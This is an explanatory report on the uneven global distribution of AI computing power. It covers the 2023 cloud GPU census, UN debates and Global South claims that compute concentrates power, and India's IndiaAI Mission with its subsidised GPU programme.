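# The global compute divide and Global South claims that AI concentrates power

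## The first count of who hosts AI computing power, 2023–2024

The global compute divide is the uneven spread, between countries, of the computing power that companies and researchers use to build and run artificial intelligence. Most of the machines are in a few countries, and most belong to American and Chinese companies. Since 2023, researchers have tried to map them, while governments and campaigners in the Global South (a loose political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) have argued that the distribution gives a few states and firms power over everyone else. That argument often mixes four separate questions: where the machines are, who controls them, who can use them, and who makes the rules. The researchers who made the first systematic map, a census of cloud data centres from October 2023, recorded where the machines are and drew conclusions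 from it about who can make the rules.

"Compute" means both this computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. The chip most used for AI is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally developed to render images. "AI accelerator" is the wider term for any chip built or suited for AI work. Developers need these chips for training, which builds a model by passing vast amounts of data through it, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Training a leading model takes thousands of fast chips working in parallel. *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* (Lehdonvirta, 2023) estimates that training ChatGPT would take about 288 years on a single GPU; OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 of them. Answering one user takes far less compute, and older chips can often handle it, but a popular service may use more compute in total for inference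 than for training.

Few organisations own chips on that scale, so most rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Each provider groups linked data centres in the same area into a cloud region, and customers choose which region to run a job in. They can therefore use chips in other countries, as when a developer in Nairobi rents them in Dublin or Virginia. But a chip's location strongly affects whose laws apply to it.

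### From location to regulatory power

A state's inspectors, police and courts work inside its borders. Its parliament can pass laws about computers abroad, but enforcing them is difficult and other states may object. Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford Internet Institute told TIME that if the machines that train or run an AI system are on your territory, "then you can enforce compliance".

The case for compute governance, or regulating AI through the machines it runs on, starts from a difference between chips and AI's other ingredients. Anyone who obtains a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it and pass it on, but chips are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) listed four consequences. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it fills a building with specialised chips and uses a great deal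 of electricity. Whoever holds the chips can deny a user access, and officials can measure how much computing power a project has. Only a handful of companies can make the chips.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a host state act through cloud providers, much as governments already require banks and airlines to check their customers, so that it would not have to send inspectors into every server hall. A provider could record who uses how much compute, verify identities, and cut off customers who break the rules. From billing records and basic technical data, it could probably tell a large training run from other work and estimate its size. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not tell what kind of data the model was learning from or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. The method is therefore better at detecting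 large undeclared training runs than at assessing the models they produce.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) links the location of AI chips to countries' power to regulate AI. A country that hosts chips could in principle demand an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before training begins. The United States also has jurisdiction over many of the leading developers, and the European Union governs a market that developers want to sell into. Most countries have neither advantage, and those without chips can't regulate AI through compute either. For a poor country with no major developer and a small market, that may have been the only promising option. The paper concludes: "A nation's computational power then equals, to an extent, its political power."

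A small host can do less than this suggests. Heim and colleagues warned that AI work may move to places with laxer oversight unless many states adopt similar rules. If a country with one modest cluster insisted on audits, its customers might rent elsewhere, and its rules would then cover its own data centres without affecting the model.

In 2024 the power was also largely untested. Heim and colleagues' main working example was US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which was meant to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Norway, a more modest example, had begun to require data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, though by the census's measure it hosted no AI compute.

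### The census of October 2023

Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins tried to find out which countries had AI chips. They listed every cloud region advertised in October 2023 by the six largest cloud providers, three American (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent). They then used the providers' websites and customer interfaces to check whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia GPUs in each region. Three of these, the V100, A100 and H100, were Nvidia's successive flagships. The other two, the A800 and H800, were versions Nvidia had made for China to stay within American export limits, before the United States extended the limits to cover them. They also interviewed five researchers, three employees of large cloud providers and two policy specialists.

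The count covered 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, with Hong Kong counted separately from mainland China. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27 and the United States 22, together nearly as many as the other 28 countries combined. China's lead disappears when the chips in the country table are separated by generation.

| Nvidia chip | Launched | Regions offering it | Countries | US regions | Chinese regions |
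|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 81 | 27 | 17 | 19 |
| A100 | 2020 | 48 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| H100 | 2023 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The ninth H100 region was in the Netherlands. No provider offered the A800 or H800 anywhere.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the best GPU available to rent there from the six providers. They treated the A100 and H100 as suited to training, and the V100 as too slow for training advanced models but adequate for inference. Besides the United States and China, fifteen countries had at least one region with A100s or H100s, and these form the "Compute North". Thirteen more had GPUs but nothing better than the V100, and these form the "Compute South". Under the paper's classification, every Compute North country except India is in the Global North, and every Compute South country except Switzerland is in the Global South. All remaining countries are in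 the "Compute Desert", where the six providers had no GPUs for rent.

India had nine cloud regions, three of them with GPUs. Two offered the V100 and one the A100, and that one region puts India in the North. Brazil had five regions, but its single GPU region stopped at the V100, so Brazil is in the South. On the authors' reasoning, Brazil could decide which AI systems run in its data centres but had little say over how developers train them. Nigeria had no cloud region of any kind and is in the Desert. So is the United Arab Emirates, which had three regions and no GPUs in any of them. In the whole of Africa, only South Africa appears in the table, with one V100 region. (The authors' text gives Latin America five GPU regions; their table adds up to six, two in Mexico and one each in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru.)

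Ten of the North's fifteen members qualified on a single A100 region: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Israel, Italy, South Korea and Sweden. Japan had three A100 regions, and Ireland, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom had two each. If one provider had withdrawn its A100s from India, India would have moved to the South. The same decision would have moved Israel, Italy or Sweden to the Desert, because they had no other GPU region. Since one company's decision could have removed most members from the North, membership is weak evidence of a lasting power to regulate.

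Lehdonvirta and colleagues were wrong to write that the Compute Desert contains all of the world's lower-middle-income and low-income countries, a claim for which they cited the International Monetary Fund's classification. India is in the Compute North, and the World Bank, whose income groups include a lower-middle tier, put India in that tier. The claim does hold for the poorest group, since no low-income country had a cloud region. India is one exception, but it is the most populous country in its income group and the most common counterexample to a simple split between North and South.

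### Why the newest chips clustered in the United States

American export controls account for much of China's position. They barred sales of the H100 to China from the chip's launch, while the V100 remained legal. The controls do not explain why Brazil, Thailand or Switzerland had only V100s. The authors drew two possible explanations for this from their interviews.

One possible explanation for the gap is slow diffusion. Nvidia is an American company with its strongest distribution networks at home, so new chips may reach American data centres first and other markets later. If so, the gap is largely a delay, and the A100 and then the H100 should reach the Compute South as the V100 did. Competition from AMD, Intel and Huawei should speed up the process.

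The other is path dependence, in which an early lead sustains itself. The first large group of companies training big models was American, so cloud providers built their biggest training clusters in the United States. Few customers train advanced models, and one interviewee saw "no point spreading the capacity everywhere". When demand grew in other countries, developers there could send their training jobs to American regions with little loss of performance, so providers did not need to install chips locally. Inference is different, because a voice assistant responds slowly if the server is too far away. If path dependence is the cause, this division of labour should last, with inference spreading around the world and training staying where it is. One reason, which Lehdonvirta suggested in 2023, may be that a medium-sized state is too small to sustain a profitable cloud industry alone.

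The census data cannot be used to distinguish path dependence from slow diffusion. The V100 was in 27 countries and the H100 in two, which is consistent with path dependence if the V100 is an inference chip. But the V100 was also six years old, and under slow diffusion any old chip would show the same pattern. A better test would measure how long each new flagship chip takes to reach countries outside the North, and whether it is still good enough for training when it arrives. A chip that arrives after the leading developers have moved on by two generations does little to close the divide.

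Law may counteract both tendencies. One interviewee expected cloud providers to build training capacity in Europe for customers whose data cannot leave it. Japan, the United Kingdom and France, which each have a substantial AI industry, each had as many A100 regions as V100 regions.

### What a count of regions leaves out

The most serious acknowledged limitation of the method is that it does not measure how many chips each region has. A region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands. Cloud providers treat the numbers as highly confidential, and none of the ten interviewees could or would supply them. The interviewees generally agreed, however, that an American region probably has more of any given chip than a region elsewhere that offers the same type.

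A later estimate suggests how much the choice of measure matters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) added up the computing performance of about 500 large AI systems, private and public. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. The earlier count of regions with GPUs had put China ahead, 27 to 22. The comparison is imperfect because the dates differ by seventeen months and the later dataset includes systems that nobody rents out. Still, a difference this large is hard to attribute to timing, and it is in the direction the interviewees expected.

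Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the dataset, gave much the same country shares for May 2025, including about 75% for the United States. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) repeated them for the world's "top 500 AI supercomputers", although the dataset is not a complete ranking. Pilz and colleagues estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage varied between companies, though after checking against other data they thought the split between countries was roughly right. The 75% figure is the share located in the United States. In its story on the UN report, the technology news site The Next Web (2026) called it the share that the United States "controls", but Pilz and colleagues had noted that a supercomputer's location does not determine who owns or uses it.

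These data also offer slight evidence on the two explanations for clustering. The American share was about 70% at the start of 2019 and 75% in March 2025. Six years of diffusion had not reduced it, which favours path dependence, although coverage is too thin for the five-point rise to mean much.

The census also left out Google's custom chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designs for its own data centres and rents to customers. The authors thought TPUs probably made up a significant fraction of all AI compute. Private clusters and government machines were excluded too. Finland is in the Compute Desert, although the town of Kajaani houses LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. Colossus, the 200,000-chip cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, would not have added to the American count, because xAI is not one of the six cloud providers.

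Lehdonvirta and colleagues recorded which provider ran each region but did not consider the providers' nationality, an omission that matters most for their argument about power. All six providers are American or Chinese, so India's one A100 region belonged to a foreign company. Such a company must obey Indian law in India, but it also answers to its home government. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can demand data that an American company holds in any country, and China's National Intelligence Law may similarly apply abroad. Ownership is at least as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The researchers named nationality as a question for future research and studied it in a second census in 2025.

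The table of October 2023 counts is too old to cite as a current list of which countries have training chips. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), world AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which compounds to roughly elevenfold over the two years after the census.

The method has lasted better, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted it in a 2025 working paper. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (the three census authors and two others) wrote the paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* treats the 2023 census as a pilot and describes an expanded version covering nine providers, which account for more than 70% of world spending on public cloud services. It also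 reports that the pilot found chips suited to training in thirteen OECD members. The other four of the seventeen places with such chips in 2023 were China, Hong Kong, India and Singapore, all outside the OECD.

The OECD has since automated the count with software that queries the providers' systems directly. It assesses each availability zone, a subdivision of a cloud region, and sorts chips into four tiers: those that can train models, those that can only fine-tune (adjust an existing model) and run them, those that can only run them, and those of no use for AI. The A100 is in the top tier and the V100 in the next, so the count still makes the distinction that separated India from Brazil in 2023. It now also includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's own chips. Each zone's tier is that of its best chip, so a zone with a handful of A100s ranks the same as one full of Nvidia's much newer B300s. The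 providers still do not disclose how many chips they have in each place.

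## The claims made at the United Nations, 2023–2024

In October 2023, the Chinese government raised unequal access to AI as a diplomatic issue. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Permanent Mission to the UN (2023) then sent the text to the Secretary-General in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*.

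In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Chinese diplomats use "unilateral coercive measures" to refer to sanctions and export controls. The ministry named no country, but the American controls on AI chips fit the description.

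The ministry wanted developing countries to have more "representation and voice" in rule-making, along with help to narrow the gap. It supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, but did not specify what powers the institution would have. It offered no chips or money. Most of its complaint concerned who makes the rules and who may obstruct whom, and it did not address where the computers are located.

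### Two resolutions without a vote

The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN member states have a seat, adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024 and another in July. American diplomats led the first and Chinese diplomats the second.

Most of the requests in the UN General Assembly's resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), concern how governments handle AI at home. The resolution calls on them to encourage testing before release, protect personal data, promote labels for AI-generated content, and stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. One paragraph covers help for developing countries, including financing and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", so the technology's owner can refuse. The resolution mentions compute once, in a clause about helping these countries to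 "harness data and compute resources".

*Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the UN General Assembly's July resolution 78/311, encouraged states with the means to do so to share knowledge, train staff and set up voluntary joint laboratories. It also encouraged the international community to increase financing. "Capacity-building" is the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, infrastructure and institutions. The resolution does not use the word "compute", and its nearest phrase is "expansion of access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills".

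| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Co-sponsors | 123, including China | More than 140, including the United States |
| Main subject | Safe AI, human rights, development | Help for developing countries |
| Legally binding | No | No |
| Money committed | None | None |

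The sponsor counts come from ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China backed the American text only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). Early sponsors from the Global South were split between the two drafts. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa were among the 55 initial sponsors of the American draft. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan among the initial sponsors of the Chinese draft. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were early sponsors of both.

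Bloomberg called the July resolution "largely symbolic", and its funding terms support that description. The Assembly asked UN agencies to act within their existing mandates and resources, and asked the Secretary-General for a report on the problems of developing countries, also "within existing resources".

Reaching consensus also meant dropping most of what China had said nine months earlier. Neither resolution contains its objections to monopolies and exclusive groups or its proposal for a governing institution. Resolution 78/311 changed the Initiative's "equal rights" to "equal opportunities" and added a proviso about respecting intellectual property. A trace of the complaint about coercive measures may survive in the preamble, where the Assembly worried that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development, without specifying whose actions. Neither text addresses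 concentrated power beyond generally encouraging fair competition.

### The Advisory Body's case about power

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened by Secretary-General António Guterres in October 2023, made a fuller argument about power. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and from government, business and civil society, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions committed no government. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), was a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in full.

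The members argued that a handful of multinational companies decide how to build and release AI systems, and that those decisions affect people in countries that had no part in them. Because a national regulator's authority ends at the border, a leading developer can have more influence over how people use its system than most countries acting alone. They concluded that this concentration of decision-making "cannot be justified" and that governance had to be global.

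That argument shows why most countries cannot manage alone, but not that the UN would do better than a smaller group of states with jurisdiction over the companies. In a poll for the report, 74% of 348 AI experts were concerned or very concerned about inequalities such as the concentration of wealth and power. The organisers recruited the experts largely through their own networks, so the result is evidence that the worry was common among people close to the UN process.

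The 2023 census treated chips as a tool states could use to regulate AI. The Advisory Body treated compute mainly as an input that poorer countries lack, and called this lack one of the biggest barriers to entry for their companies. In a second survey, about 70 respondents with relevant knowledge rated the barriers to using AI for development in poorer countries. Lack of compute ranked second, just behind poor communications infrastructure.

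The members also wrote that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters "capable of training large AI models" is in a developing country. They took this from the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, and conceded in a footnote that most such machines have no GPUs and are of limited use for advanced AI. The claim also doesn't count China as a developing country, though the Chinese government does. The 2023 census is better evidence for the same general point because it checked for AI chips.

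Another footnote describes a company in the Global South that spent $70 million on a three-month training run. The members wrote that owning the GPUs would have cost many times less than renting them. They showed no calculation, and the saving probably depends on keeping the chips busy for years afterwards, which a company with one model to train may not be able to do.

### Seven recommendations and a fund without a figure

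The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI, with an annual report;
- a policy dialogue between governments and other parties, twice a year;
- an exchange where standards bodies would compare and reconcile their work;
- a network of training centres, which would also share compute and data;
- a global fund for AI;
- a framework for the use and exchange of training data;
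- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

None of these bodies would have power over a company or a state. The members considered an agency able to monitor and enforce, but found that nobody had yet made the case for one. They also found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

The fund relates most directly to compute. Governments, companies and philanthropists would give it money or contribute computing time, models and data. It would pass these on, partly through the training centres, to developers whose countries lack machines and cannot afford to buy them. Users would share computers by the hour and pay "reasonable usage fees" towards upkeep. An independent board would oversee the fund, with seats for governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies. The members cited as models CERN, the European physics laboratory that pools its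 member states' money and equipment, and Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries.

The members thought it unrealistic to promise compute that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire", and wanted instead to "put a floor under the AI divide". The shared machines would train small and medium-sized models, for instance models that teach farmers in their own language. The members described the sum they had in mind only as "relatively modest".

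The Body hoped that wider access would also reduce the power of a few technology companies. The fund would probably have only a small effect on that power. If a cloud company donates computing time, a university in Lusaka can train a model it could not have trained before, but the company still owns the machines and can stop donating.

### What the 118-country figure measures

The most quoted finding in the report is that 118 countries are party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, while seven countries are party to all of them. The Advisory Body counted which governments had endorsed or joined each of these:

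- the OECD AI Principles (2019);
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019);
- the group drafting an AI convention for the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation (2022–2024);
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum (2022);
- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the AI safety summit in Britain (2023);
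- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the summit that followed (2024).

The seven countries included in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). No other country could have been included in all seven, because one of the initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers.

The figure of 118 also depends on the choice of initiatives. The Body deliberately left out UN instruments, namely the two resolutions of 2024 and a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The Assembly had adopted both resolutions by consensus, so including either one would have brought the number of countries in none of the initiatives close to zero. The Body disclosed the omission in its report, but its press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence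 Releases Proposals* (2024), described the sample only as "seven recent prominent AI governance initiatives".

The figure therefore measures only exclusion from selected groups, but that exclusion differs sharply by region. The 118 include 48 of 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group. The largest developing countries are not among them, because Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa all belong to the G20.

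The count also gives every initiative the same weight. Governments outside the Council of Europe's drafting group lost a chance to shape a treaty, whereas those that missed the Bletchley summit lost a chance to attend and sign a non-binding declaration.

### What governments took up

On 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, by consensus. They agreed to create the scientific panel and to begin a global dialogue on AI governance, which were the Body's first two recommendations. They did not create the fund, but asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing that would take the proposal into account.

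The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) says the Body's recommendations provided "inspiration" for the Compact. This influence probably came through the Body's interim report of December 2023 and its consultations, because governments could not have negotiated the Compact in the three days between the Body's final report and the Compact's adoption.

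### Access, dependence, exclusion and colonialism

Participants in these debates often moved between four complaints that need different evidence and have different remedies.

Unequal access is the easiest claim to document. *UNGA adopts proposal by China on AI* (Zhang, 2024), published in the state-owned China Daily, reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that most people, especially in developing countries, had no real access to AI. The 2023 census supports this complaint for training chips, but it is weaker for finished services, since anyone with a phone and a connection can use a chatbot that runs on another continent. However, only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, according to figures from the UN's telecommunications agency cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026).

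The claim of economic dependence is about ownership. Okolo and Raji argue that the cost of training forces most countries to adopt systems designed by foreign companies, often with Western data. These systems can work badly with local languages and conditions, yet their makers dominate the market and local firms do not grow. A new data centre in Nairobi would not resolve this complaint if an American company owned it and ran American models on it.

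The 118-country figure is partial evidence of exclusion from rule-making. Okolo and Raji add that exclusion also happens less formally, when large companies set standards in practice because their products are so widely used, and when other governments copy European law. But governments excluded from international groups can still make their own rules. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and by July 2025 about 13 African countries had national strategies or draft policies.

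The most far-reaching charge is "digital colonialism". In a 2019 article in *Race & Class*, using South Africa as the main example, Michael Kwet argued that American companies' control of software, hardware and networks lets them extract rent and data from the Global South and gives them political power there. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, cite Kwet for the view that Northern firms mine the South's data and resources with little local benefit. They add that the divide is part of a historical pattern of exploitation, not just a coincidental outcome of market forces. Okolo and Raji use "technological colonialism" more loosely, to mean reliance on systems from abroad.

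Establishing Kwet's charge would take evidence that value flows out of a country on terms its people could not realistically refuse, which a map of chips cannot provide. The colonial analogy is weakest on force, since cloud companies sell subscriptions rather than rule by conquest, although a government that can choose only between foreign suppliers has limited room to bargain. Kwet also singled out the United States, but a country that rents everything from Huawei is just as dependent as one that rents from Microsoft.

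The remedies can conflict. Renting more computing power from the big American and Chinese providers is the quickest way to widen access, but it deepens the dependence that Kwet and others object to. Building national capacity reduces that dependence but costs more and takes longer. Representation in international forums would not by itself give countries more chips.

### Chinese interests and slow forums

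One reply to China's position is that it serves China's own interests. Bloomberg presented the two resolutions as part of a contest in which the US and China each try to write the rules and portray the other as destabilising. Fu gave that reading some support. At his press conference on the day the Assembly adopted the Chinese text, he attacked a rule the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June, which would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. China raised the same objection to restrictions on chip exports.

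Fu said the rule did not foster an inclusive business environment. Both resolutions contain the words "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". In the American-led text, the Assembly recognised a need for more collaboration to provide such an environment. In the Chinese-led text, it called on the international community to provide one. Fu's criticism of the United States drew on the Chinese-led wording, which the United States had co-sponsored.

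ABC News reported that Fu gave a different account of China's motives. Fu said China had acted because the gap between North and South was widening, and because it wanted the UN, "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", at the centre of AI governance. In this view, American restrictions would split the world into rival standards and rules. Both motives can be real. Neither affects whether African researchers have enough GPUs, but they help to predict what China will support. Lifting American restrictions would benefit Chinese companies first, and would do little for a country that cannot afford the chips.

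Another objection is that a forum of 193 states is too slow for AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI partly agreed, acknowledging the UN system's shortcomings and finding selective groups "understandable at an early stage", while governments were still experimenting. But it argued that rules for a technology that crosses borders eventually need to cover every country, or developers can move to wherever the rules are weakest. China's Initiative indirectly addresses the objection by openly favouring "consensus-based decision-making" and "a gradual approach".

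The record of 2024 suggests that how quickly a forum acts depends heavily on what its members have to give up. The Assembly adopted the American draft ten days after the UN circulated it and the Chinese draft after six, though at least the American one followed months of negotiation. Neither text was binding. The Council of Europe's much smaller group needed about two years to draft a binding treaty.

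## National AI computing programmes and who controls them, 2024–2026

Some governments started paying for AI computing at home while diplomats debated unequal access at the UN. These governments call their efforts sovereign AI programmes, which aim to build or secure computing, data and models under national control. India's programme is one of the easier ones to examine because ministers regularly answer questions about it in parliament. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, then about US$1.25 billion (a crore is ten million).

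### How the IndiaAI Mission works

India's government mostly pays for time on GPUs that companies own and run. Companies bid to supply the GPUs, and the lowest bid for each type sets the price. Startups, researchers, students and public bodies apply through an online portal, and the government covers part of their bill. The 14 suppliers include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

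The price of ₹65 per GPU-hour that ministers usually quote is an average over very different chips. Lokmat Times (2025) reported that an hour on an H100 cost ₹92 in July 2025. The lowest bid for that chip had been ₹153, according to veda.ng, a personal website that compiles tender results and parliamentary answers. A 40% subsidy reduces that bid to about ₹92.

The IndiaAI Mission's original target was 10,000 GPUs. By March 2026 the count had reached 38,231, junior IT minister Jitin Prasada told parliament (Lokmat Times, 2026), and in November 2026 the government was still giving the figure as "more than 38 thousand". The count covers chips that companies have agreed to supply, some of which arrived well after they were counted. In June 2025 suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed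 Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

The whole programme has much less computing capacity than one leading data centre. Colossus 2, the largest in operation in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or roughly 1.3 per chip. If all 38,231 of the Mission's chips were H100s, they would need about 50 megawatts, a nineteenth as much as Colossus 2. The gap in computing power is probably wider, since newer chips do more work per watt. The Mission's chips are also spread over six cities and more than a dozen companies, so no developer could easily use them all for one training run.

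### Idle chips and Indian models

By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and granted them 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Running continuously, 38,231 chips would use that allocation in about ten days. The average project received about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough to keep one eight-GPU server busy for almost seven months.

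The total almost certainly leaves out the companies chosen to build national models. The best known, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 17.9 million GPU-hours, nearly twice what all 237 projects received together. The reported bill was ₹247 crore, of which the government paid ₹99 crore. These terms come from Indian press reports relayed by veda.ng, and the parliamentary record does not confirm them. However, they are consistent with the tender prices, at ₹138 per GPU-hour before the subsidy.

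Much of the capacity has stood idle. The Economic Times, citing a letter from the Mission to its suppliers, reported that the Mission had assigned 12,638 of 33,099 committed GPUs to users, who were using 7,418, or 22% of those committed. These figures are also second-hand, but a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

Some of the reasons are practical. In interviews for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), a consultant complained of a seven-day limit on leases, which is awkward for anyone adjusting a model over several weeks. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the chips suit inference better than advanced training. This cannot be true of the first bidding round, where 12,896 of the 18,693 GPUs were H100s, but it may be true of later rounds. Subbarao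 also wanted guarantees of reliable service and simpler applications for researchers with little experience of writing proposals.

In response, the government plans to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world. In a new round for 10,000 more GPUs, it will also buy five years of computing time in advance and allocate it as applications arrive. If it buys time on every chip around the clock, the total would be 438 million GPU-hours. At the average hourly price of ₹115 from earlier bids, that would cost about ₹5,000 crore, nearly half of the Mission's budget, before users pay their share. The new terms would also shift the risk of idle chips to taxpayers from the companies, which have carried most of it until now.

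Spending has been slow. By February 2026, almost two years into the five-year Mission, the agency that runs it had received ₹401 crore, or 3.9% of the budget, according to a parliamentary answer cited by veda.ng.

The Mission has produced models, however. The government first chose 12 teams from more than 500 proposals, according to its press office, PIB, and has since brought the number of chosen proposals to 20. The developers keep the intellectual property. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Gnani has built a speech-to-speech model, Avataar a video generator, and BharatGen, led by IIT Bombay, a set of multilingual models. Several of these came out at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reported that they sometimes beat leading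 foreign models on tests in Indian languages, especially at reading documents. This is a narrower achievement than matching those models in general, but it is close to the Mission's aim.

### Territory, operators and chip makers

Whether this gives India control depends on how control is defined. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) split "compute sovereignty" into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They repeated the 2023 census, adding the European cloud providers Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud to the original six.

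The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators. The United States hosted 26 of the 132, China 22 and the European Union 27. American companies operated 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The United States and China therefore hosted 36% of the regions with accelerators, while their companies operated 95%.

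These regions are in 33 countries, 24 with chips suited to training and nine with chips suited only to inference. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* takes this breakdown from the paper. The Decoder instead gives a total of 32 countries, and the consultancy Deloitte gives 34. Brazil was the only South American country that qualified. The 2023 census had also found GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so either the providers had withdrawn their old chips there or the researchers no longer counted them.

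India has thousands of H100s on its own territory, in Mumbai, Hyderabad and other cities. How much of its AI computing is Indian-run depends on which providers are counted. None of the nine providers in the census is Indian, so by its figures every AI region in India is foreign-run, as in 2023. Hawkins and her co-authors acknowledged that smaller local companies may add meaningful capacity, and the Mission's suppliers are a good example. Most of them are Indian, although Netmagic belongs to Japan's NTT. The Mission has made a difference among these smaller companies. But Amazon and Microsoft have announced investments in India of tens of billions of dollars, so the Indian-run share may shrink even as the Mission grows.

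India depends entirely on other countries for its AI chips. The Mission's suppliers use processors from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, all American companies. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, the government's description of the programme, says that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". It does not name the country, but Taiwan makes most of them.

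### Who runs data centres outside the United States

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the large public clouds and compiled 775 data centre projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about sovereign computing projects in each of 193 countries. They then checked the sources by hand and recorded who operated each project. Because few projects publish their chip numbers, they used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. Investment totalled $360 billion, including projects not yet built.

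| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company or body (outside China) | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

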